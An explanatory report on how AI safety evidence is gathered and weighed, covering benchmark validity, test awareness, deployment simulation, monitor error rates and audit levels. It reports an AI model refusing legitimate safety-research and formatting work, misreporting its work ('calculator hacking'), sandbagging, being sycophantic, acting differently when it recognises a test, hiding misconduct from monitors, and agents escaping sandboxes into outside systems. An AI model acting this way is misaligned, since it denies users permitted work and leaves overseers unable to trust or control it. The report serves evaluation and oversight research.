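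Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The benchmarks came from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts took part in the review. For each benchmark, the reviewers distinguished the property of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the scoring rule. In the GSM8K benchmark, for instance, the property is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one. The table gives the share of benchmarks whose authors followed some practices that make a claim about the property easier to believe.

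| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the property | 78.2%, though nearly half of these definitions are contested |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Choose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Present any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

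Vague definitions are a particular problem for safety. Alignment benchmarks often try to measure properties whose definitions are disputed, such as harmlessness, so two tests of the same named property can give high scores to different behaviour.

At least 27% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed relied partly on items chosen because they were easy to obtain. They give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's high score on the exam wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

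A benchmark may be valid even if its authors present no evidence for it. Some of the reviewers' judgements were also hard to make, and when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers published academic benchmarks, whereas many of companies' pre-release tests are private. Readers can still use its advice to ask what else affects a score. For example, if a test happens to require background knowledge, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring that knowledge separately and adjusting for it.

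Readers may also take a valid score as evidence of a property it doesn't measure. Accuracy on single attempts measures how often a model is right, but a buyer may take it to mean that the model is dependable. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 86%.

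Independent errors alone could explain a drop of about this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the set unusually hard for models, so the 86% isn't an estimate for everyday easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is less relevant to a product that handles only text.

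### Whether the test conditions resemble use

A model's failure rate depends on the requests it receives. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 20% of requests in Swahili and to none in English, and 5% of requests in use are in Swahili and the rest are in English. Testing only in English would reveal no harmful replies, however many prompts were used, but 1% of replies in use would be harmful.

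Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison used one measure of similarity based on shared words and another based on a language model's representation of meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

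This is good evidence that neither benchmark represents ordinary traffic. But these benchmarks are meant to imitate attacks, and a benchmark could do that well while differing greatly from everyday use. Kaur makes no claim about how closely they resemble real attacks, since no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to similar behaviour, because two very different requests can draw the same harmful reply.

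A developer can avoid much of this problem by building the test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
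3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use an AI grader to count the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same grader on real conversations and compare the rates.

The match with real use is close but incomplete. The main study excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. It also tested only the next reply, so it couldn't show how users would have responded to the new model. However, early experiments with longer simulations gave no meaningful improvement.

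Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model make up the tools' responses. They then showed an AI judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator more information, including the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance. They had tuned the simulator against a judge of this kind, so a different model might still tell the two apart.

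### Why a model may look safer in a test

If a model fails to break into a practice network, a report may wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill. The testers may have given it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. This is called weak elicitation, and it can happen even when the model is trying its best. A model may also have the skill but hold back on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, can lead to sandbagging. It can also distort tests that don't measure skill, for instance if a model passes up a chance to cheat that it would take in real use. However, a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

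The remedies differ too. More time and better tools help with weak elicitation but may not help with sandbagging. In the UK exercise, further training helped to expose sandbagging. More realistic tests reduce evaluation awareness but don't fix weak elicitation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its tests may not draw out everything a model can do. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours on a test that had taken five months to build. AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" and said the models can probably do more. The simulated network had no human defenders, though, so the result doesn't establish a minimum for the harm the models could do to a well-defended company.

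Some of the best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour comes from experiments that edit its written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes one it ran with OpenAI in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When the researchers removed passages in which o3, an OpenAI model, considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions, such as withholding information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. However, it covers only one model, and the size of the effect may differ in others.

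Models don't always write down that they suspect a test. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which used tools that read the model's internal activity and found signs of unstated evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time. The model expressed evaluation awareness in only 0.8% of cases. Written reasoning that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

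Apollo concludes that when evaluators lack access to a model's workings, they should always assume that evaluation awareness is present and materially affects the results. It wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's full reasoning, its internal activity, versions with weaker safety training, and the means to suppress signs that the model has recognised a test. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from this access, and its co-author AVERI promotes outside auditing of AI companies. The argument is still partly sound, because repeating the o3 experiment requires the ability to edit the model's reasoning. But the evidence shows only that awareness sometimes matters, which is not enough to support Apollo's conclusion. Deeper access can also mislead evaluators, as the false confessions in the AuditBench experiments showed.

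Sending more prompts doesn't help if the model recognises the whole series as a test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of recognising the series and then behaving well throughout. However many prompts the testers send, its chance of passing can't fall below 30%, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result (unsafe versus safe) can't fall below 0.3. A reader who started with even odds should still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 23% or more. Kaur points out that a catch rate measured on a model known to be unsafe will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and the known one didn't.

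### How well models tell tests from real use

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside a leading AI company, with tasks such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. A copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the tools' responses.

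The team varied the purpose of the research, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research would change the model itself or a different one. A model with aims of its own might have reason to undermine some of the tasks, such as research meant to make a model less inclined to preserve itself.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI judge flagged a small share of runs, but the flagged runs that people read were all false alarms. In most of these, the model had taken a worse approach and given reasonable grounds for it.

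Refusals make this result less reassuring. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with the safety research, sometimes objecting to its aims and sometimes saying that people should oversee it. A model that openly refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it in secret, so these runs provide little evidence about whether the models would do so. The refusals did match some behaviour outside the test. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help the researchers with their own work, once when asked to format the descriptions of these scenarios.

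To check whether the simulation was convincing, the team collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They then gave the three Claude models, but not GPT-5, a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most did slightly worse than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated transcript came from a sabotage scenario, the models usually identified it.

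AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the work on those three models, distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as unrealistic tool responses, from awareness that comes from the task. The simulation mostly dealt with the first kind, but the sensitive subject matter still showed the models that they were being tested.

Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion during a test may matter less than it seems. A sensitive task that makes the model suspicious in a test would probably also make it suspicious in real use, and its behaviour could be the same in both. Their comparison can't settle the question because it compared sabotage scenarios with everyday coding. A better check would use real research tasks that are equally sensitive, but AISI staff may have few to offer.

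Some models also said, without being prompted, that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the team couldn't read its reasoning, so its result isn't comparable. Souly and colleagues call their findings initial evidence that the early Opus 4.5 isn't inclined to sabotage, and they accept that a model could still pass if it sabotaged only when it was confident that nobody would notice.

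Tests built from real conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than conventional evaluations are. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled about 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations. It wrongly labelled almost the same share of real conversations, 5.4%, as tests.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all its attempts at competition mathematics problems as tests, but its reasoning on those problems never mentioned that its alignment was under evaluation. Its reasoning mentioned this 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming and 0.018% of the time in real conversations. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to check whether the model behaves differently when tested, but it doesn't prove that it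 does.

### Forecasts compared with what happened after release

Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, then measured the actual rates. They changed their method after the model's release, but fixed the forecasts before looking at those rates. They also analysed three earlier releases retrospectively. In total, the study used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026.

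The forecasts correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, drawn from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, were right in 7 of the 13. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the forecasts' success rate runs from 64% to nearly 100%. When misbehaviours that the difficult prompts don't cover were included, the forecasts were right 84% of the time. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, so the method was also good at telling common misbehaviours from rare ones.

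The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A company relying on this forecast would have badly underestimated a known problem. Yet the same method would have discovered the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, if OpenAI had been using the method then. Finding a new fault is a separate ability from estimating how often it will happen, and the evidence that the method can find new faults comes from a single, fairly common fault.

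To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were the ones it had received in use, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and ChatGPT. These differences caused most of the large errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the main suspected cause, but a forecast for a later model would be better evidence of that than the analysis of this one.

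On average, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a company can't use the simulation only where it works best. But assuming no change can never give warning of a new danger. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning than its average accuracy suggests, provided it doesn't also predict many large changes that never happen.

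The same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after release. If it missed half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecasts would look accurate even though the true rate was twice as high. Agreement between the two figures is evidence that the simulated replies resemble real ones, but not that the grader grades replies correctly.

Rates also changed after release, often varying more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed the instructions it gives the model. So a forecast that was right in the first week may be wrong two months later.

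Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but a doubling in the rate could easily go unnoticed. WildChat's users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT, and the data may work less well for forecasting the behaviour of other companies' models.

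All of this comes from OpenAI's study of its own models. Other developers could run the same comparison on theirs. Readers should give more weight to a pre-release test if its earlier forecasts and their outcomes are on record.

### When good results outweighed testers' doubts

A test can involve real users in real conditions and still mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

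The update did well on most of OpenAI's evaluations of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and it went ahead because users had responded well.

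The A/B test had realistic conditions, and OpenAI gives no sign that the model recognised it as a test. Its weakness was construct validity. It measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like replies that agree with them, so sycophancy could raise the score. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made it more sycophantic. A test is unlikely to catch a fault if it relies on the same signal that rewarded the fault in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. Good results for each change are therefore weak evidence about the combined update.

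Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and said it would block future launches on the basis of such impressions even when the numbers looked good.

The testers' instincts were right in this case, but OpenAI doesn't say how often a harmless update had also felt off to someone. Without that false-positive rate, it is hard to say how much weight the next such warning deserves. Even a warning too unreliable to stop a launch can justify a quick test of whatever the testers noticed. OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process only after it had withdrawn the update.

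## Interpreting alarms from continuous monitoring

Some faults appear only once people are using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations.

Monitors are meant to catch such faults while a system is in use, but their alarms are harder to interpret than test results. A monitor may check millions of transcripts (records of what a system said and did), nearly all of them harmless, whereas a test may have a few thousand prompts, many chosen to bring out a fault. Conditions also change during monitoring, as users find new tasks and developers update the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that these changes complicate comparisons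 between models, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks one million transcripts, ten of which are harmful. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Monitor raises no alarm | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
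| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are right, even though the monitor is good, because harmful transcripts are so rare. An alarm multiplies the odds that a transcript is harmful by 900, but this raises the probability from about 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 112. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless transcripts.

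An alarm from this monitor is a reason to read the transcript, but it doesn't establish that something went wrong. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, likewise explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

If a person spends five minutes on each of the 1,009 alarms, finding the nine harmful transcripts takes 84 hours. A second, slower check can reduce the work. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about eight harmful and ten harmless transcripts reach a person, and nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct. But overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first, since a model that flags the same harmless transcripts would remove few false alarms.

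OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer monitoring system. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the system, the first layer uses classifiers that need little compute to read the model's internal activity, and OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. A third layer can examine the agent's whole history and run code. On sensitive work, a fourth compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

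False alarms still limit how OpenAI can respond. Only alarms from the training of its most advanced models can alert someone at any hour. For most other activity, OpenAI sends alerts only during working hours, and it has switched them off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

The number of alarms is also a poor guide to whether harm is increasing. If harmful transcripts in the example doubled from 10 to 20, the monitor would raise about nine more alarms, well within the random variation of roughly 32 either way. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because users had found a new, harmless use for the system, the monitor would raise 100 more alarms even though harm had not increased.

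### Estimating how common a behaviour is

When a behaviour is less rare, an alarm rate can help to estimate how often it happens. The starting point is the earlier formula for an AI judge's measured rate, with the false-positive rate written as 1 − specificity:

alarm rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

alarm rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

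Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the correction:

true rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a monitor with 80% sensitivity flags 2% of transcripts. The estimate then depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% |
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 0% |
| 97% | −1.3% |

At 98% specificity, the monitor would flag 2% of transcripts even if none were harmful. A rate can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is a sign that the assumed specificity is wrong for these transcripts. Sensitivity matters less here. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate at 99% specificity would rise from 1.3% to 1.7%.

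Measuring specificity precisely requires many labelled transcripts. If people label 200 harmless transcripts and the monitor flags two of them, its estimated specificity is 99%, with a 95% interval from 96.4% to 99.9%. The estimated rate of harm could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.4%. Narrowing the margin of error on specificity to 0.2 percentage points would require about 9,500 harmless transcripts.

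For very rare harms, the correction is useless in practice. The ten harmful transcripts in a million add only 0.0009 percentage points to the alarm rate, and measuring the false-positive rate to within that margin would take about 47 million labelled transcripts. Reading all 1,009 alarms is much easier. If nine are confirmed as harmful, dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of ten harmful transcripts. This requires a trustworthy figure for sensitivity but none for specificity.

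### Using AI judges whose error rates are uncertain

The same correction applies when an AI judge grades replies. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The researchers estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its grades with human labels on a small sample of replies. The judge then grades a much larger sample. The test converts the limit into an alarm rate and lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty in both samples.

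Suppose the limit is 5% harmful replies. People label 1,000 replies and find 30 harmful ones. The judge catches 24 of those 30 and wrongly flags 10 of the other 970. At these error rates, if 5% of replies were harmful, the judge would flag about 5.0% of all replies. But the error rates are estimates, so when the judge grades 10,000 more replies, it must flag fewer than 4.1% of them for the model to pass. Grading 100,000 replies would raise that threshold only to 4.2%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

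The judge may not be worth using in this example. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass about 95% of the time on the 1,000 human labels alone, and about 92% of the time with the judge's 10,000 grades. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge helps, which a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity would meet here. The condition gets harder to meet as failures become rarer, which is a drawback for safety monitoring.

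The paper's abstract claims a guarantee for samples of any size, but the theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. The paper also notes that the method may lose precision when failures are rare. In its experiments, prediction-powered inference, a rival method that also combines human and AI labels, was usually better at passing models that deserved to pass. The paper's method has the advantage of showing how good the judge is.

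Both the correction and the test assume that the human labels are right. Afrasyab (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations, so a safe answer had to recognise that information was missing. Four AI judges each accepted between 66% and 84% of 50 answers as suitably cautious. Of two independent clinicians, the stricter accepted 52% and the other 70%. The judges were clearly lenient compared with the stricter clinician, but much less so compared with the other.

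The choice of judge also changed which of four models looked safest. Judges tended to give better marks to models from their own developer, so one set of error rates can't correct every model's scores. The evidence is limited because the 50 answers came from only 33 different prompts, and 14 of those could still be answered after the deletion.

A monitor's error rates can also differ between models. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation avoids differences in what users asked for, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card as reporting a substantial decrease in how well its written reasoning can be monitored. If nearly all the flags were correct and the monitor's sensitivity had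 fallen from 80% for Sol to 40% for Astra, the flags would halve with no change in behaviour. Nothing suggests that sensitivity fell that far, and the monitor also checks the model's actions, so Astra may well behave better, but the flag counts alone can't show by how much.

Training can also lower a monitor's sensitivity. A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. Diario TI reports that OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example sets off its monitors.

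### Missed cases that nobody reviews

Verification bias arises when people check some of a test's verdicts more thoroughly than others. With monitors, this usually means that people read only the transcripts that caused an alarm. In the example, they would read 1,009 transcripts, confirm nine as harmful and record no missed cases, which could make the monitor's sensitivity look like 100%. Their records would look the same if the monitor had caught only nine of 100 harmful transcripts.

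Reviewers can estimate how many harmful transcripts a monitor misses by reading a random sample of those it did not flag. Suppose one million transcripts include 1,000 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 900. Reviewers who read a random 5% of the unflagged transcripts should find about 5 of the 100 missed cases. If they find 5, they would multiply by 20 to estimate 100 misses, which gives a sensitivity of 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%.

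OpenAI similarly sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first monitoring layer to the next one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Internal Codex use and the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) of its most advanced models go straight to the AI reviewer. The sample can therefore show what the first layer misses, but not what the later layers miss. Finding those later misses would require people, or a different and stronger method, to review some of the activity that the AI reviewer had passed.

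A 5% sample is less informative about very rare harms. If the monitor missed only one case among 998,991 unflagged transcripts, the sample has a 95% chance of not including it. By the rule of three, finding no missed cases in a sample of about 50,000 is compatible with up to 60 missed cases overall, so a monitor with nine confirmed alarms could have a sensitivity as low as 13%. Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by sampling more of the transcripts that nearly caused an alarm and giving each of them less weight in the estimate. This works well only if the missed cases came close to causing an alarm.

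*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' responses to it. A complaint can expose a case that no existing monitor was designed to detect, although users won't complain about a deception they haven't noticed.

### High scores from superficial cues

Developers can measure a monitor's error rates on a dataset of labelled transcripts, but the labels may be predictable for reasons that have little to do with danger. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested for this in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* by applying very simple rules to three datasets of AI agents' actions.

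The first dataset, LinuxArena, includes records of agents attacking software systems and of agents working honestly. The researchers ranked 576 records by average command length alone. In random pairs of one attack and one honest record, the attack had the shorter average 91% of the time. This difference may reflect how the dataset's creators collected the two kinds of record.

In the second dataset, drawn from the AgentDojo benchmark, the rule used the name of the tool an agent was about to use to predict the most common label for that tool. An F1 score is close to 1 only if a rule catches most unsafe steps and most of its flags are right. The rule's F1 score was 0.901 when the data used to build it covered the same areas of work as the test, but only 0.495 when the test covered new areas. A monitor that had learned this shortcut would score very well when tested on familiar areas but could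 fail in a new product.

In the third dataset, drawn from AgentHarm, flagging every step gave an F1 score of 0.836 because 72% of the steps were unsafe. The same rule would score about 0.00002 on the million transcripts of which ten were harmful. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the dataset's base rate.

These results show that shortcuts exist, but they don't show that monitors use them. Among LinuxArena records with commands of similar length, an existing AI monitor still told attacks from honest work well, so it wasn't just responding to length. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested for reliance on a cue more directly by editing 64 steps from the AgentDojo data in ways meant to leave their safety unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the monitor, agreed with the original labels 73% of the time. Rewording a tag that marks outside content raised this to 82%, and replacing tool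 names with meaningless codes lowered it to 62%. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in all three versions, so the differences came entirely from false alarms.

GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions barely changed under the same edits. The 64 steps weren't a random sample, and nobody independently confirmed that the edits preserved each step's meaning. Even so, a reader who sees a high score for a monitor should ask what a trivial rule scored on the same data, and whether the test included kinds of work that the monitor's developers hadn't used.

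### What OpenAI discloses about coverage and errors

A monitor can't catch harm in activity it doesn't check. If it covers 90% of activity and catches 90% of the harmful transcripts there, it catches 81% overall, assuming harm is equally common in the rest. The METR and Redwood exercise focused largely on estimating the share of agents' activity that OpenAI monitored up to July 2026, and it found gaps in coverage (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

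OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex use, and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that monitoring also covers most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal one that uses tools. The share of activity monitored across these settings could be nearly all or much less, depending on how heavily the excluded settings are used.

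Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October post gives no figures for the monitoring system's detection rate. The post does report that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol.

The post also describes two incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI replayed the agents' behaviour with its current monitors running, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect new incidents, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring system in response to this one.

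In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is better evidence, since the incident was new and the response was real. But an escape the monitors missed might never have come to light, so one success can't show how often they catch escapes.

The check of Ash's screening program was much smaller but more informative about errors, because the clinicians also read conversations that the program hadn't flagged, which avoids verification bias. For a system like OpenAI's, readers could estimate the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the share of alarms that were right from four numbers: the transcripts checked, the alarms raised, the alarms that people confirmed, and the harmful cases that people found in a random sample of the transcripts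 that raised no alarm.

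## Judging the auditor's access, independence and thoroughness

The company that runs a monitor usually holds all four of those numbers, and outsiders can check them only if the company shares its records. Most evidence about leading AI systems has the same problem. Readers therefore have to judge the auditors as well as their results, by asking what the auditors examined, what the company let them see, who paid them, and who could edit or block the report.

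### What the auditors examined

An audit can be right about the system it covers and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. One cause is that developers run many models at once, including internal research models and versions made for particular customers, while auditors may see only the best-behaved ones. Suppose one of a company's ten systems has a serious fault, and the auditors examine two at random. If they catch 90% of the faults in systems they examine, they have an 18% chance of finding this one. If the company picks the two systems, the chance could be lower still.

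A product can also change while its model stays the same. Adding a tool, loosening a filter or rewriting the model's instructions may make harm more likely, so test results from last month's configuration may not apply to today's product. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm inside a program that lets it take many actions in a row.

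Security audits can go wrong in a similar way if auditors find that a company's public product is well defended but don't check where the company stores the model's weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading developers have lost research secrets to theft.

A good report lists the systems the company runs, which ones the auditors examined, and how those were configured. It also gives a date and states what would make its conclusions out of date. The METR and Redwood review meets part of this standard, because readers know it describes OpenAI's monitoring only up to 21 July.

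### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit is designed to provide. At each higher level, auditors need more time and access and take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What auditors check directly | What they take on trust | Can it deal with deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | How one system behaves in the auditors' own tests, with its safety filters on and off | The company's written statements, including those about training | Unlikely to detect it |
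| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Several systems with all safeguards removed, a sample of the company's own tests, internal records and interviews | That the records and samples are genuine and representative | Somewhat better, but still designed mainly to find errors |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internal workings of all models, and any area that concerns the auditors | Much less, though a careful deception might still succeed | Aims to detect it |
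| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and governance as a whole | As little as possible | Designed to rule out any deception large enough to matter |

The difference between error and deception matters because a company has good reason to want a favourable report. A developer might accidentally give auditors an outdated version of its model, or it might deliberately give them a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. An AAL-1 audit could miss either. At AAL-2, auditors check that they were given the same model as customers by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs, which should expose a crude swap. A company determined to mislead them could still withhold incident records or coach its staff.

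When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, no audit could rule out deception. They described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Accountants make a similar distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. In a review, which gives limited assurance, an accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't make sense. The accountant then reports only that nothing came to their attention that suggested a serious misstatement. In a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, the auditor tests individual records, seeks confirmation from outsiders such as banks, and states a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is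 high but not absolute. It covers both fraud and error, but auditors are more likely to miss fraud because someone is trying to hide it.

AAL-1 is close to an accountant's review. AAL-2 involves much more direct checking but, unlike a financial audit, offers little protection against deliberate deception. Readers who take "audit" to mean the kind of assurance given for a company's annual accounts will therefore expect too much from either level.

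The AALs also describe what auditors do, but don't measure how often they find hidden faults. Nobody has published that rate for AAL-2 audits, so it could be 30% or 90%. Until someone measures it with planted faults, a higher level is a reason to expect a better audit, but it isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Why access isn't evidence

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. Companies have begun to offer more. Huo reports that in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

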